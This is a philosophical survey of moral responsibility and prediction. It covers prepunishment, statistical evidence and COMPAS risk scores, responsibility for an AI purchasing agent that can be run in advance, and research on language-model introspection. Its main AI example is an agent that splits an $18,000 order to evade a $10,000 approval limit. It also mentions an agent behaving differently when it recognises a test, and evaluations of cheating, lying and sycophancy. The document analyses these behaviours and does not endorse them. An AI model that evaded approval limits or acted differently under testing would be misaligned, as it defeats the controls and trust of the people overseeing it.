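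But the Code doesn't let a court convict without the step, even on other evidence that is just as good, which suggests that the step is more than evidence. However reliable the mutants are, John has committed no attempt while he is sitting at home with no gun and no plan. Greene can reply that the law often fixes in advance, for practical reasons, what counts as enough evidence, and Beebee suggests that we could see the requirement of a step in this way. Greene also takes seriously the possibility that the law punishes John for his intention and his step, but only if he would have gone on to kill. This explains why the step is indispensable and why turning back matters. Greene points out that we can equally say the law punishes John for what he would have done, but only if he took the step. The two descriptions give the same verdicts, so we can't tell from the statutes which is correct.

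There is still a moral reason to prefer the version in which John is punished for what he did. If punishment depends mainly on what someone would do, it is unclear why they must also have formed an intention to do it. *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck* argues that New's position, taken to its conclusion, would allow us to punish people for bad character before they have formed any wrongful intention. Such a law could allow the bookkeeper to be punished on the first of the month. The law of attempt would require her to do something first. If her manager walked in on the twentieth after she had entered the amount and her own account number, a prosecutor might well charge her with attempted theft and would have little need for the auditor's note.

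### If nobody doubted the prediction

Much of the resistance to prepunishment comes from doubt about the prediction, which is reasonable because a real auditor could be wrong or could prevent the theft. We can remove that doubt by imagining that Beebee's time travelers bring back a film of the bookkeeper making the transfer, and that nobody can stop her or punish her afterward.

Yaffe thinks that it would still be wrong to punish her now. A just punishment requires an actual crime, and for all we know the future is not yet real, even when we are certain how it will turn out. He argues that the person must also be able to see the punishment as just, which requires accepting the act as her own, and that nobody can do this with an act that isn't real yet. It seems risky to rest the case on a theory of time that many philosophers reject. It may be enough to make the simpler point that a guilty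 verdict would be false on the first of the month, because she has not yet taken the money. The law could introduce a new verdict of "will steal", but we would then need an argument that it justifies the same condemnation, and the examples of soldiers and pilots do not provide one.

Smilansky's concern about respect still applies given the film, in a slightly different form. On the first of the month, the bookkeeper still has a duty to leave the money alone, and the police can properly tell her so. If they also jail her for the theft then, they are asking her to keep a duty while punishing her for breaking it. Lake adds that she could hardly find the punishment reasonable if she did not yet know of or intend the theft, since from her point of view she can still decide whether it happens.

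This objection may not be decisive when the crime is terrible and there will be no other chance to punish it. But it doesn't depend on doubting the prediction or rejecting determinism, so a compatibilist can accept it. It also doesn't help the bookkeeper after the twentieth, when she has taken the money and the police can punish her for something she has done.

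## Statistical predictions of conduct in criminal trials and sentencing

Before a court can punish the bookkeeper for the theft, the prosecution must prove that she committed it. Suppose the records show that someone made the transfer from her computer, but not who, and the prosecutor wants to tell the jury that 95 in 100 people with her debts and opportunity steal. A criminal court would almost certainly exclude this statistic. Yet if the jury convicted her on other evidence, a judge in many parts of the United States could consult a score built from similar statistics before deciding how long to imprison her. Geddes notes in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that decisions about pretrial detention, sentencing and parole all require predicting what a person will do.

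Courts can be strict about statistics at sentencing too, when they are deciding what someone has already done. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), describes the case of Charles Shonubi, who had smuggled heroin into the United States eight times. The trial court multiplied the amount officials found on him by eight and sentenced him for the total. After he appealed, the prosecution estimated the total from the amounts that other smugglers had carried through the same airport. In 1997 the appeals court rejected that estimate as well, because the figures "relate to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically".

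### Free acts without probabilities

Lawyers distinguish *trace evidence*, such as a fingerprint, which a crime leaves behind, from *predictive evidence*, which starts from an earlier fact about a person and infers what they probably did. Many theorists think that predictive evidence is too weak or unreliable for a trial. Pundik, in *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* (2020), objects that if an inference is good enough for predicting what someone will do, it is hard to see why it can't help to show what they did. He explains the courts' resistance differently:

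1. We can infer a person's conduct from a group they belong to only if some cause connects the two. Otherwise the statistic may be a coincidence, like the close match between Maine's divorce rate and American margarine consumption.
2. If a cause outside the person's control produced the conduct, they did not act freely.
3. A criminal conviction presupposes that they did.
4. So a court that convicts on such a statistic treats the same act as both free and unfree. If the cause was not at work in this person's case, the statistic is no evidence against them.

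Suppose a kind of radiation gives everyone exposed to it blotchy skin and an irresistible urge to attack people. If Richard arrives at a hospital with blotchy skin, the staff can reasonably infer that he will be violent and restrain him. But a prosecutor can't use the blotches to prove that Richard attacked someone earlier that day and then ask the jury to blame him, because they are evidence of the attack only if the radiation made him do it, in which case he was not free. Pundik thinks the same is true if the radiation produces the urge in only 80% of people. Either it produced the urge in this defendant, who was then not free, or it didn't, and his blotches are not evidence that he attacked anyone.

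Living in a neighborhood with a lot of gun crime does not give anyone an irresistible urge, so to exclude crime rates as well, Pundik needs a stronger assumption. This is the *unpredictability condition*, which says that a free action has no probability at all. In his example, Broyer stands outside a bank, torn between robbing it and walking away. He has reasons for both, which will explain whichever he does. But if his choice is free, even an observer who knew everything about him could not say that the robbery was 30% likely, or 70%. Pundik accepts that we can predict much of what people do, such as drinking coffee every morning, but he thinks these acts are predictable because habit or addiction produces them, and so they aren't free in the sense that blame requires.

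This would explain why courts accept some evidence that also relies on generalizations. People with a murder victim's blood on their clothes are more likely than others to be the murderer, but the stains are a result of the murder, not a cause of it. The same is true of DNA left at the scene. When a court rules out a paralyzed suspect, it assumes only that the killer was able to move, not that good health causes murder.

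It would also explain why courts accept forecasts in bail decisions. Like the hospital, a judge who detains someone before trial need not assume that the conduct she fears would be culpable. Sentencing is harder to explain. Judges sometimes give a shorter sentence to a man who abused children because he was abused as a child. If that abuse partly caused his crimes, prosecutors should be able to use it as evidence that he committed them. Pundik therefore suggests that the leniency rests on something else, such as mercy or the greater harm that prison would do him.

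If the unpredictability condition were true, the auditor's envelope might help the bookkeeper after all, because his success in predicting the theft would be evidence that she did not steal freely. We could then blame her at most for earlier choices that had made her a person who would steal. Pundik tends to think that free will, if it exists, is unpredictable, but he doesn't defend this view. He argues only that, if true, it would justify what the courts do.

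### Keeping the assumption even if it is false

Pundik (2023), in *La prueba predictiva en los procesos penales*, argues that criminal law should treat people as if they had unpredictable free will, whether or not they do. The law already assumes some things that are plainly false, such as that every defendant knows every criminal prohibition. In his view, a conviction has to condemn the offender in a way the public will accept. If enough people believe that free choices are unpredictable, they will see a verdict that relies on crime rates as blaming someone for an act that wasn't free.

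Pundik admits that nobody knows how many people believe this. Perhaps few do, since most participants in the brain-scanner experiments held Jill responsible for the vote that scientists had predicted.

His other argument fits those experiments better. A neighborhood's crime rate doesn't describe what the defendant thought or wanted, so the public may wrongly conclude that her thoughts and wishes made no difference, and excuse her much as participants excused Jill when the scientists altered her vote. Pundik concedes that this may not apply to evidence of bad character, and that one would have to show why the courts shouldn't just correct the mistake. Excluding relevant evidence also leads to more wrong verdicts, though courts already accept this when they exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally.

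A popular rival explanation is based on incentives. If living in a rough neighborhood made you more likely to be convicted whether or not you had committed a crime, you would gain less by obeying the law. Pundik prefers his own account, but the incentive explanation has the advantage of not depending on beliefs about free will.

### Free choices that form a pattern

The unpredictability condition conflicts with the undetermined version of the bookkeeper's case, in which 95 in 100 people like her steal. Picinali (2016), in *Generalisations, Causal Relationships, and Moral Responsibility*, raised this kind of objection to an earlier version of Pundik's argument. Suppose 95% of people with a certain disease act violently. The disease may contribute to the violence without being enough to cause it, because each patient must also choose to be violent, and that choice may be undetermined. A libertarian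 could then accept the statistic as evidence and still blame the patient.

Pundik replies that partial influence is hard to define. One suggestion is that a cause merely makes its effect more probable, but there are counterexamples. Two assassins have the same target, and only one will have time to shoot. The better shot, who would hit 90% of the time, stands back for a colleague who hits 50% of the time, and the colleague kills the target. The colleague's shot caused the death although it made the death less likely. This is a good objection to defining a cause as whatever makes its effect more probable, but Picinali doesn't need that definition, only the possibility that free choices form a pattern.

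Another suggestion is that a bad environment leaves people with less freedom. Pundik fears that courts would then have to treat some racial groups as less free than others, whereas criminal trials treat all defendants as equally capable of freedom. This is a serious reason for courts not to treat freedom as a matter of degree, but it doesn't show that a fully free choice can't have a probability.

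Motives and past convictions are also a problem for Pundik's theory. Courts usually admit evidence of motive, and both American and English law allow prosecutors to use earlier convictions for child molestation. Picinali argues that a person's own beliefs and desires may explain both the earlier crime and the later one. On a compatibilist view, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, that doesn't excuse him if he was still responsive to reasons. If a defendant claims he had no reason to kill his wife, for instance, Pundik would let prosecutors use a motive to show that he had a real choice to make, but not that he was more likely to kill her. If Pundik is right, some current court practice is mistaken, which makes his theory a less convincing explanation of that practice.

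Pundik's theory also leaves out the best-known cases. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao, 2023) describes a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one refused. Many people think a court should not convict any of them on that figure alone. But being in the yard did not cause anyone to attack the guard, so Pundik's argument doesn't apply. He accepts this for a similar case about people who enter a rodeo without paying.

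Chiao traces our unease to a feeling that showing that something is true of many people like you is very different from showing that it is true of *you*. He thinks this contrast is hard to defend. We trust eyewitnesses because of generalizations about how well people see and remember. A judge who denies bail after considering a defendant's age, unemployment and drug use is also generalizing, but from her own experience instead of tested data.

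### What a high score means

A defendant may complain that a risk score is inaccurate, that it is unfair, or that using it denies her agency. These complaints are distinct, though easily confused, because a more accurate tool could still be unfair, and one that is both accurate and fair might still disregard her agency.

Jorgensen traces risk scores to Chicago in 1933, when parole boards began to sort prisoners into nine groups using facts such as marital status, work history and earlier arrests. How likely a high-scoring defendant is to offend depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of the whole population who will offend. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people will offend. Suppose also that a tool has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of future offenders, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of everyone else.

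| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged person will offend is

80 / (80 + 990) ≈ 0.075, or about 7.5%.

A flagged person is more than seven times as likely to offend as the average person, but more than nine in ten of those flagged will not offend. The tool is correct for 89.9% of people, whereas one that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99%. If 40% of the population were going to offend, the same tool would flag 3,200 future offenders and 600 others, so about 84% of those flagged would offend. A tool that works tolerably well on people the police have already arrested could therefore be nearly useless for screening a whole city.

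Courts in many states use COMPAS, the tool from Lima and colleagues' experiments. Jorgensen reports measurements of its performance from 2016 to 2018. The company that makes COMPAS put its accuracy at 68% for predicting whether a person would be arrested again within two years. An outside audit of defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that police rearrested 61% of those COMPAS had rated as higher risk. Of those it had rated as likely to commit a violent crime, police rearrested only 20% for one. A rule that used only a person's age and number of earlier convictions did at least as well as COMPAS overall. All these figures count arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

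### Errors that fall unequally

COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, at roughly 65% for each, but its errors differed by race. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it wrongly rated 40.4% of Black defendants and 25.4% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it wrongly rated 47.9% of white defendants and 30.9% of Black defendants as low risk.

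Better data might reduce such differences, but an imperfect tool cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags for groups that offend at different rates. Suppose the tool in the table has the same sensitivity and specificity for two groups, and that 40% of one group and 20% of the other will offend. About 84% of the people flagged in the first group will offend, but only about 67% of those flagged in the second. Designers could make these percentages equal only by accepting different error rates, so they have to decide which kind of equality matters more.

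### Variables a person can avoid

The complaint about agency would remain even if these problems were solved. Jorgensen quotes Ronald Dworkin's view that detaining someone on a statistical prediction, however accurate, is unjust because it denies her equal respect. But a judge who reads that a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending has not concluded that the defendant can't refrain. Jorgensen thinks the problem is making a person bear extra burdens because of what *other people* did.

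She therefore interprets the right to individual treatment as a claim to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. A court or police force may use a variable to predict crime only if people can deliberately control it, if they can find out that it counts and roughly how, and if any burden they can't avoid brings greater benefits to those who bear it. This rules out race, sex, age and signs of disadvantage such as income and neighborhood. It might allow the police to note who buys large quantities of ammonium nitrate, which can be used to make bombs. Similarly, a firm might watch for bookkeepers who switch off the second-signature rule, as long as it tells them it is doing so. An honest bookkeeper could then avoid suspicion by leaving the rule on, whatever other people with her debts tend to do.

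One objection is that criminals will learn which variables count and avoid them. Jorgensen answers that this does little harm if the variable is closely connected to the crime. A would-be bomber who stops buying fertilizer will find it harder to make a bomb.

A bigger difficulty is that her conditions exclude some of the best predictors, including age. She doubts that the remaining predictors would forecast street crime well enough to be worth using, and thinks financial crime is a more promising application. Changing the predictions to answer the objection about agency may therefore make them less accurate, which was already a complaint against them.

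Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”* (2025), thinks Jorgensen still allows too much. For example, COMPAS includes a question about how often people feel discouraged, which may look like something they control but can depend on where they grew up. More fundamentally, Sabera argues that nobody should be punished more than they deserve for what they have done, and that a forecast can't make them deserve more. This seems right about sentencing, where extra months for a predicted offense come close to punishing a crime before it happens, but less clearly right about milder measures. If the bookkeeper switched off the second-signature rule, her firm could fairly check her accounts more closely, even though a court could not fairly add a year to her sentence for a theft she had yet to commit.

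## Whether an artificial agent that can be run in advance can be responsible

The engineer could run a copy of the purchasing agent the evening before and see that it would split the $18,000 order, so he did not need statistics like those behind a risk score to predict it. Nobody can predict a person this way, so if predictability ever makes an agent less responsible, we should expect to see it in software.

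### Running the choice first

Developers usually build such an agent around a language model, a program that takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities using *weights*, a long list of numbers set during training. To pick the next piece, it typically uses a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting value (the *seed*) into a sequence of numbers that looks random but is fixed by the seed. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022) uses the same kind of generator to fit a machine that needs random choices into a deterministic world. A copy with the same weights, input and seed should give the same output, so an engineer should be able to learn the agent's output in advance by running the copy first.

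In practice the outputs sometimes differ. Computers round long decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the arithmetic most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server that handles many customers at once may add in a different order on each run. If two continuations are almost equally probable, a difference this small can change which one the program picks, and then everything after it. The supplier may also update the model between runs, or a price that the agent looks up may change. Engineers who control their own hardware can prevent most of this, but those who rent the model over the internet often can't.

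### What randomness adds

Suppose the firm wants an agent that is harder to predict. Many language models have a setting called *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the output. To keep things simple, treat the agent as making a single choice between splitting the order and asking for approval. If its score for splitting is higher than its score for asking by d, and the temperature is T, its chance of splitting is

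1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

Suppose that d is 2, and that a memo explaining why the firm has an approval limit would change it to −2. (These figures are invented.)

| Temperature | Chance of splitting without the memo | Chance of splitting with the memo | Difference the memo makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 4 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |

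At a temperature of 2, the best prediction for an engineer who doesn't know the seed is a split, which is right 73% of the time. But the memo now has less than half its former effect on the agent's choices. If control means responding to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza hold, the agent has lost some control. If the engineer then learns the seed, he can predict every choice again, although nothing about the agent has changed.

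A quantum device generates random numbers without a seed that someone could learn. But Hadley points out in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* that one could record such numbers and cut them into the gear wheels of a clockwork machine. Nobody could tell from the machine's decisions whether the numbers came from the wheels or from the quantum device.

### Theories that require unpredictability

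Krausová and Hazan (2013), in *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence*, make unpredictability part of their definition of free will. They write that a free will can form its own purposes and intentions and change them "deliberately and unpredictably". They compare it to a driver who can leave her usual route whenever she likes, even for no logical reason. They think a machine that only builds new rules out of old ones could not reach an original understanding of anything, and they propose giving artificial general intelligence a quantum random generator so that it could make a completely illogical decision at any time.

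The driver is appealing mostly because she can question her route, which doesn't require chance. Krausová and Hazan also describe Peter Tse's theory that neurons can reset the criteria for a person's later decisions. A deterministic program could also revise its criteria, and a copy of it would revise them in the same way.

Sanchis (2018) argues in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* that an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately replace it with a random one. In his example, an agent has to travel up to ten kilometers. It drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is gray and walks if the weather is nice. One sunny day it decides to walk, but then a switch trips, for reasons the agent may not know, and it picks at random between driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is. Sanchis admits that an agent with only the random part would be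 erratic, but he thinks the predictable part makes up for this. However, if the purchasing agent had decided to ask for approval, and a switch had then tripped and made it split the order, we would call that a fault. We would hardly give the agent credit if it had decided to split the order and the switch had made it ask for approval.

*How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) relies on the limits of computation instead of chance. It identifies a free action with the execution of an uncomputable function, and argues that a program can be unpredictable in this way because it can take its own code as input. Turing's proof does rule out a general method for predicting every program, but an engineer who runs a copy of the agent in advance needs to predict only one program, which finishes within minutes. If the agent reads its own code, the copy will too.

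Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* discusses a more demanding idea, "Knightian freedom", which is physical unpredictability so deep that nobody could even assign probabilities. It resembles Pundik's condition that free actions have no probability. Ordinary software seems to lack it, since anyone can estimate the chance of each output by running enough copies. Aaronson sets aside other aspects of free will as possibly beyond science, so his idea alone doesn't determine whom to blame.

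In the same debate, Hadley proposes a deterministic model that does not require unpredictability. He distinguishes indeterministic free will, which he thinks no test could detect, from the familiar experience of being able to do otherwise. To reproduce that experience, he describes an agent that values independence and responds when something challenges it. The Conversation's *How to build a computer with free will* gives a human example. A right-handed person signs her name with her right hand almost every time, but she could use her left. If a challenge made the purchasing agent change its usual behavior, the engineer could give the copy the same challenge and see the change in advance.

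We also have a practical reason to doubt that freedom requires unpredictability. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes criteria for language models that have to make moral decisions, including "broad predictability", meaning that their answers may vary but should reliably match widely shared moral standards. If freedom required unpredictability, making an agent dependable would make it less free. We don't think dependability makes people less free, as Hobart saw when he noted how much of our praise is prediction.

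### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that free will does not require unpredictability. On his account, anything that meets three conditions has free will:

1. *Intentional agency*: it acts toward goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action it could take.
3. *Causal control*: those beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

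He explains the third condition with two counterfactuals. When someone raises her arm to vote yes in a committee, her intention controls the movement if she would not have raised her arm without it, and would still have raised it with that intention in similar circumstances. The purchasing agent passes this test if it split the order to avoid waiting for approval, would not have split it without that intention, and would still have split it if the request had been worded differently or the order had been for $14,000. It fails if the split depended on an irrelevant detail of the request. High temperature weakens the second counterfactual, because an agent with the same intention would often do something else.

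List doesn't like alcoholic drinks and orders something else every time he goes to a restaurant. Friends who know this can predict his order, but he still has a choice. They predict correctly because they understand the reason for his choice, so their success isn't evidence that he has no choice.

List argues that even an agent running on deterministic code can have alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Given the agent's exact weights, memory, input and seed, only one output is possible. But if we describe the agent only by its goals and beliefs, say that it wants to buy supplies quickly and thinks approval takes two days, then both splitting the order and asking for approval are possible. Our best explanations of what agents do are at this second level, and List thinks it is the one that matters for free will. The engineer's copy reproduces the agent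 at the first level, so its success doesn't show that the agent had no alternatives at the second.

An incompatibilist will object that a vague description always leaves several outcomes open. A coin toss has two possible results if we leave out the force of the thumb, but nobody thinks the coin could have chosen tails. List can answer that explaining an agent's choice presupposes that the agent had options, while explaining a coin toss does not. That seems a fair answer for someone who accepts Lewis's account of "can", but it won't satisfy incompatibilists who hold every past fact fixed.

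The restaurant example adds a complication because List's preferences also belong to the second level, and friends who know them can still predict his order. He must therefore hold that a preference can explain a choice without making the alternatives impossible. He says something similar about Luther, who he thinks could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values.

Chess programs also consider options and choose the one with the highest score, but List does not credit them with free will. He would attribute free will only where treating something as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than any alternative. We can describe a chess program just as well, and more simply, as a rule that takes each board position to the next, and a thermostat needs an even simpler description.

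Strictly speaking, a language model is also a rule that takes inputs to outputs, but writing out the rule would not help anyone understand why the purchasing agent split the order. List treats the usefulness of the intentional stance only as evidence of agency, much as a driving license is evidence that someone can drive, so the agent would not lose its free will as soon as researchers found a better mechanical explanation. A copy of the agent doesn't provide such an explanation, because it only repeats the behavior.

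List does not say that any present system has free will. He notes, for instance, that some critics doubt whether language models have stable beliefs, since their answers can change with the wording of a question. Frank Martela (2025) argues that agents built on language models already meet the three conditions. According to Mindplex's *AI agents show signs of free will*, he examined Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary drone with the abilities of modern unmanned aircraft. Martela says they have *functional* free will, as distinct from physical free will. List avoids this distinction because it could suggest that the functional kind is inferior, and he thinks free will is never a physical property.

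### From free will to responsibility

If List is right, the purchasing agent might have free will and still not be responsible for anything. He thinks great apes probably have the basic capacities for free will, but he thinks responsibility also requires moral agency, including the ability to think about right and wrong.

In a 2011 book about organized groups such as companies, List and Philip Pettit set out three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice in which it could do right or wrong, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) applies these conditions to language models.

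The purchasing agent meets the first condition, since splitting the order evades a rule that protects the firm. Dai doubts that language models generally meet the third, because a model may write that one action is better than another without being able to carry out either. That is a good point about a chatbot discussing moral dilemmas, but the purchasing agent can act on its choices by placing orders. Dai also argues that a model could at most be responsible for particular pieces of text, not for wider patterns of harm. For example, if a thousand copies of the agent each bought a little extra stock and together caused a shortage, none of them would have chosen the shortage.

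The second condition is the hardest to assess, because an agent that writes a sensible paragraph about fraud when asked about approval limits may still ignore such considerations when it acts. We can only guess whether the bookkeeper would have lost her nerve on hearing about the client's daughter, but the engineer can run copies of the agent, add a sentence to the request, and see what happens. He could tell one copy that the manager is free to approve the order within five minutes, another that the limit followed a theft, and a third that the supplies aren't urgent. The changed requests must look ordinary, since an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently. If the agent splits the order every time, it is like Peter, whose gambling compulsion no reason could overcome. If it stops splitting the order in the right cases, it has some of the responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza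 require. So running an agent in advance can provide evidence that it meets a condition for responsibility.

Such tests would not satisfy critics who hold that a moral agent must be conscious, or must understand morality and act for moral reasons instead of merely in line with them. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes their view. But List thinks consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. It may matter more for accountability in Shoemaker's sense, since something that feels nothing could hardly have the empathy he requires.

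Dai raises a different problem. Holding someone responsible involves a penalty or some other response meant to shape her future conduct, and it isn't clear what that would be for a language model. Producing an answer does not change the model's weights, so it learns nothing from the episode itself. Developers could retrain it, but then they would have to decide how it ought to behave, and Dai thinks we should hold people to account for that decision. A threat in the agent's instructions might also change its behavior. For example, a copy might stop splitting orders after reading that the firm would otherwise shut it down. But this would not show that being shut down would be bad *for the agent*, as two weeks in jail would be for the bookkeeper.

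How serious this is depends on what blame is for. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) surveys what philosophers have said blame does. It may deter wrongdoing, make people more sensitive to moral reasons, lead the wrongdoer to feel remorse, protest against what she did, or adjust a damaged relationship. Remorse seems to require that the wrongdoer can feel pain at what she has done, but a protest against the split order could still show everyone else at the firm that the limit matters. Gogoshin assumes that AI systems cannot deserve blame, and argues that we lose little of value if we stop blaming them.

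Dai also draws on Charles Taylor's view that real agents have purposes of their own. A computer is "calculating the payroll" only because people use it for that, and if someone used the same program to calculate pi, it would be calculating pi. The purchasing agent likewise buys supplies because the firm wants them. But those who take the hard line about Ernie hold him responsible even though Diana chose his character, so they can't rule out an agent's responsibility just because its purposes come from a designer. Taylor's stronger point is that things matter to people and animals, and it is unclear whether anything matters to the purchasing agent.

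Fenoglio thinks that no capacity could make a language model accountable, because accountability is a position within a social practice. Someone in that position can be challenged to justify what she said or did, can be sanctioned, and loses standing if she has no good answer. Only the human participants now hold this position, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could change that. Companies are an encouraging precedent, because the law lets them own property and be sued. A firm could give its AI purchasing agent a budget for compensating suppliers and withdraw the agent's authority after repeated abuses. That would give the agent a place in a system of claims and penalties, but it wouldn't settle whether the penalties meant anything to the agent.

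According to List, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders held in 2004 that something could be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility. On this view, we could say that the purchasing agent did something wrong, and stop it from doing so again, without implying that it deserves blame.

### Weights, a single run, or the product

Even if these problems had answers, we would still need to know what to hold accountable. List says free will belongs to the whole choosing system and not to the computer it runs on, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. But "the system" could mean several things.

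The most natural candidate for blame is the run that received the request that morning, since it weighed the options and placed the orders. If that run ended a minute later and left no memory, deleting what remains of it would be pointless as punishment. If it kept a memory, someone could confront it with what it did and ask it to cancel one of the orders. The copy run the evening before made the same decision for the same reasons, perhaps without any sign that its orders would not be carried out. If blame depends only on the decision, the copy deserves as much as the original. If the engineer had run a thousand copies to be sure, all of them would then be equally guilty, which is hard to take seriously.

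This suggests looking at what the runs have in common, which is mainly the weights. Retraining could correct them. But the same weights may also run in hundreds of other firms, under instructions that never led them to split an order, and retraining would change those agents too. Retraining could also reform the agent's character overnight without the agent accepting any criticism. The retrained model may have no record of the order, whereas the bookkeeper, when she reforms, remembers the theft and can apologize for it.

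The deployed product combines the weights with the firm's instructions, the agent's memory and tools, and its $10,000 limit. It lasts from one request to the next, so it can build up a record. The firm could correct it in many ways, such as making it add together all orders from one request, lowering its limit or taking it out of service. The product also seems the best candidate for answerability, because the reasons for the split may lie in the instructions as much as in the weights. Its own account of those reasons may be invented after the fact, but the engineer can test it on a copy. If the product says that it split the order because the supplies were urgent, the engineer can see whether a copy still splits it when they aren't.

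However, the firm and its suppliers chose nearly everything about the product, so correcting it mostly means correcting what they did, and their liability is a separate matter. The bookkeeper who makes a decision is the same person who remembers it, learns from it and serves the sentence. With the purchasing agent, different things may do each of these, and perhaps nothing serves the sentence.

### If nobody could run a copy

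Suppose the firm destroys every copy of the agent but one and connects that one to a quantum random generator, so that nobody can run its choices in advance. The agent would understand the approval limit no better than before, have no more to lose from a penalty, and gain no place in the practice of demanding and offering reasons. With only one copy, it would be somewhat clearer which thing had acted, but that is because copying had caused both the predictability and the confusion over who should answer.

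Libertarians have another reason to excuse ordinary software, since a program with a fixed seed has never made an undetermined choice. The quantum generator would remove this reason, but its random numbers would not give the agent the conflict between two efforts that Kane also requires.

Suppose instead that someone could scan the bookkeeper on the nineteenth and run a copy of her through the next day. The copy takes the money, and on the twentieth she does too. A perfect match might persuade an incompatibilist that her choices are determined, but otherwise the scan excuses her no more than the auditor's envelope did. She still knew whose money it was, could have been moved by the client's troubles, and will be there on the twenty-first to explain herself to him.

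## How well language models predict their own behavior

Before trusting the purchasing agent with a $10,000 limit, the engineer could ask it what it would do with an $18,000 order. If it says it would split the order, the firm can add a warning to its instructions or keep it away from large purchases. If it says it would refuse and later splits one, the firm might hold the answer against it, as it would if the bookkeeper had given her word. Both uses depend on the answer reflecting information about this particular agent. But a language model learns from a lot of text about how AI assistants behave, so it could give the same answer without any information about itself.

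### Predicting a word

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on records of their own responses, then asked them to predict features of responses they had not yet given, such as the second character. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same records of Llama's behavior, was correct 31.8% of the time. Binder and colleagues concluded that Llama had some access to information about itself that an outsider lacked. The advantage did not extend to predicting long outputs or whether a model would defer to a user's opinion.

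GPT-4o may have done worse because it is a very different model. A fairer comparison would use a model nearly identical to the one being predicted. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They measured which of two sentences each model found more probable, and separately asked it which was better English. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. These models hadn't been trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, but it offers another explanation of what they found.

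Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models without special training predicted their own behavior better than other models did, including a given word of their answer and their choice in an ethical dilemma. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behavior more than explanations from other model families do, even when those other models are stronger. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes two small models, each trained on facts about itself and the other, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. The positive results are hard to dismiss, although neither of those studies compared a model with a nearly identical one.

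In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested introspection more directly by changing a model's internal activity. He added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed it. In another experiment, he put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense. The model called the word an accident, but accepted it as intended if he had also injected the pattern for bread beforehand. The ability to tell intended outputs from accidents would help anyone asking an agent for its reasons, though Lindsey calls these abilities "highly unreliable".

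Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such models are monitoring themselves at all. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model toward a concept without anyone altering its internal activity. Four openly available models often reported an injection anyway, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's own models, so it is unknown whether those would have made the same mistake. Detecting a current thought is also a different ability from predicting one's later behavior.

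### Predicting a tendency

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares fifteen ways of predicting how language models will behave on nine evaluations, which cover behaviors including demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. The twelve entries are six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the last three each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

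Each evaluation covers several *conditions*. In the evaluation of giving in to users, each condition is an academic subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. The score is the correlation r between predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behavior, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A model that predicts 0% for every subject therefore scores zero, even if it rarely gives in, because its predictions don't show where it gives in more often. Blandfort and Pawar measured the size of the prediction errors separately.

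Measured rates are themselves noisy, so they estimated the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach and dropped cases where this was too low. They chose the wording of the questions on one set of conditions, wrote down their main claims, and then scored the predictions once on conditions they had held back. These are the averages:

| What the predictor had | Whom the question was about | r |
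|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| The same description | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | The model itself | +0.19 |
| The same rates, read by a different model | The first model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
| The same items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
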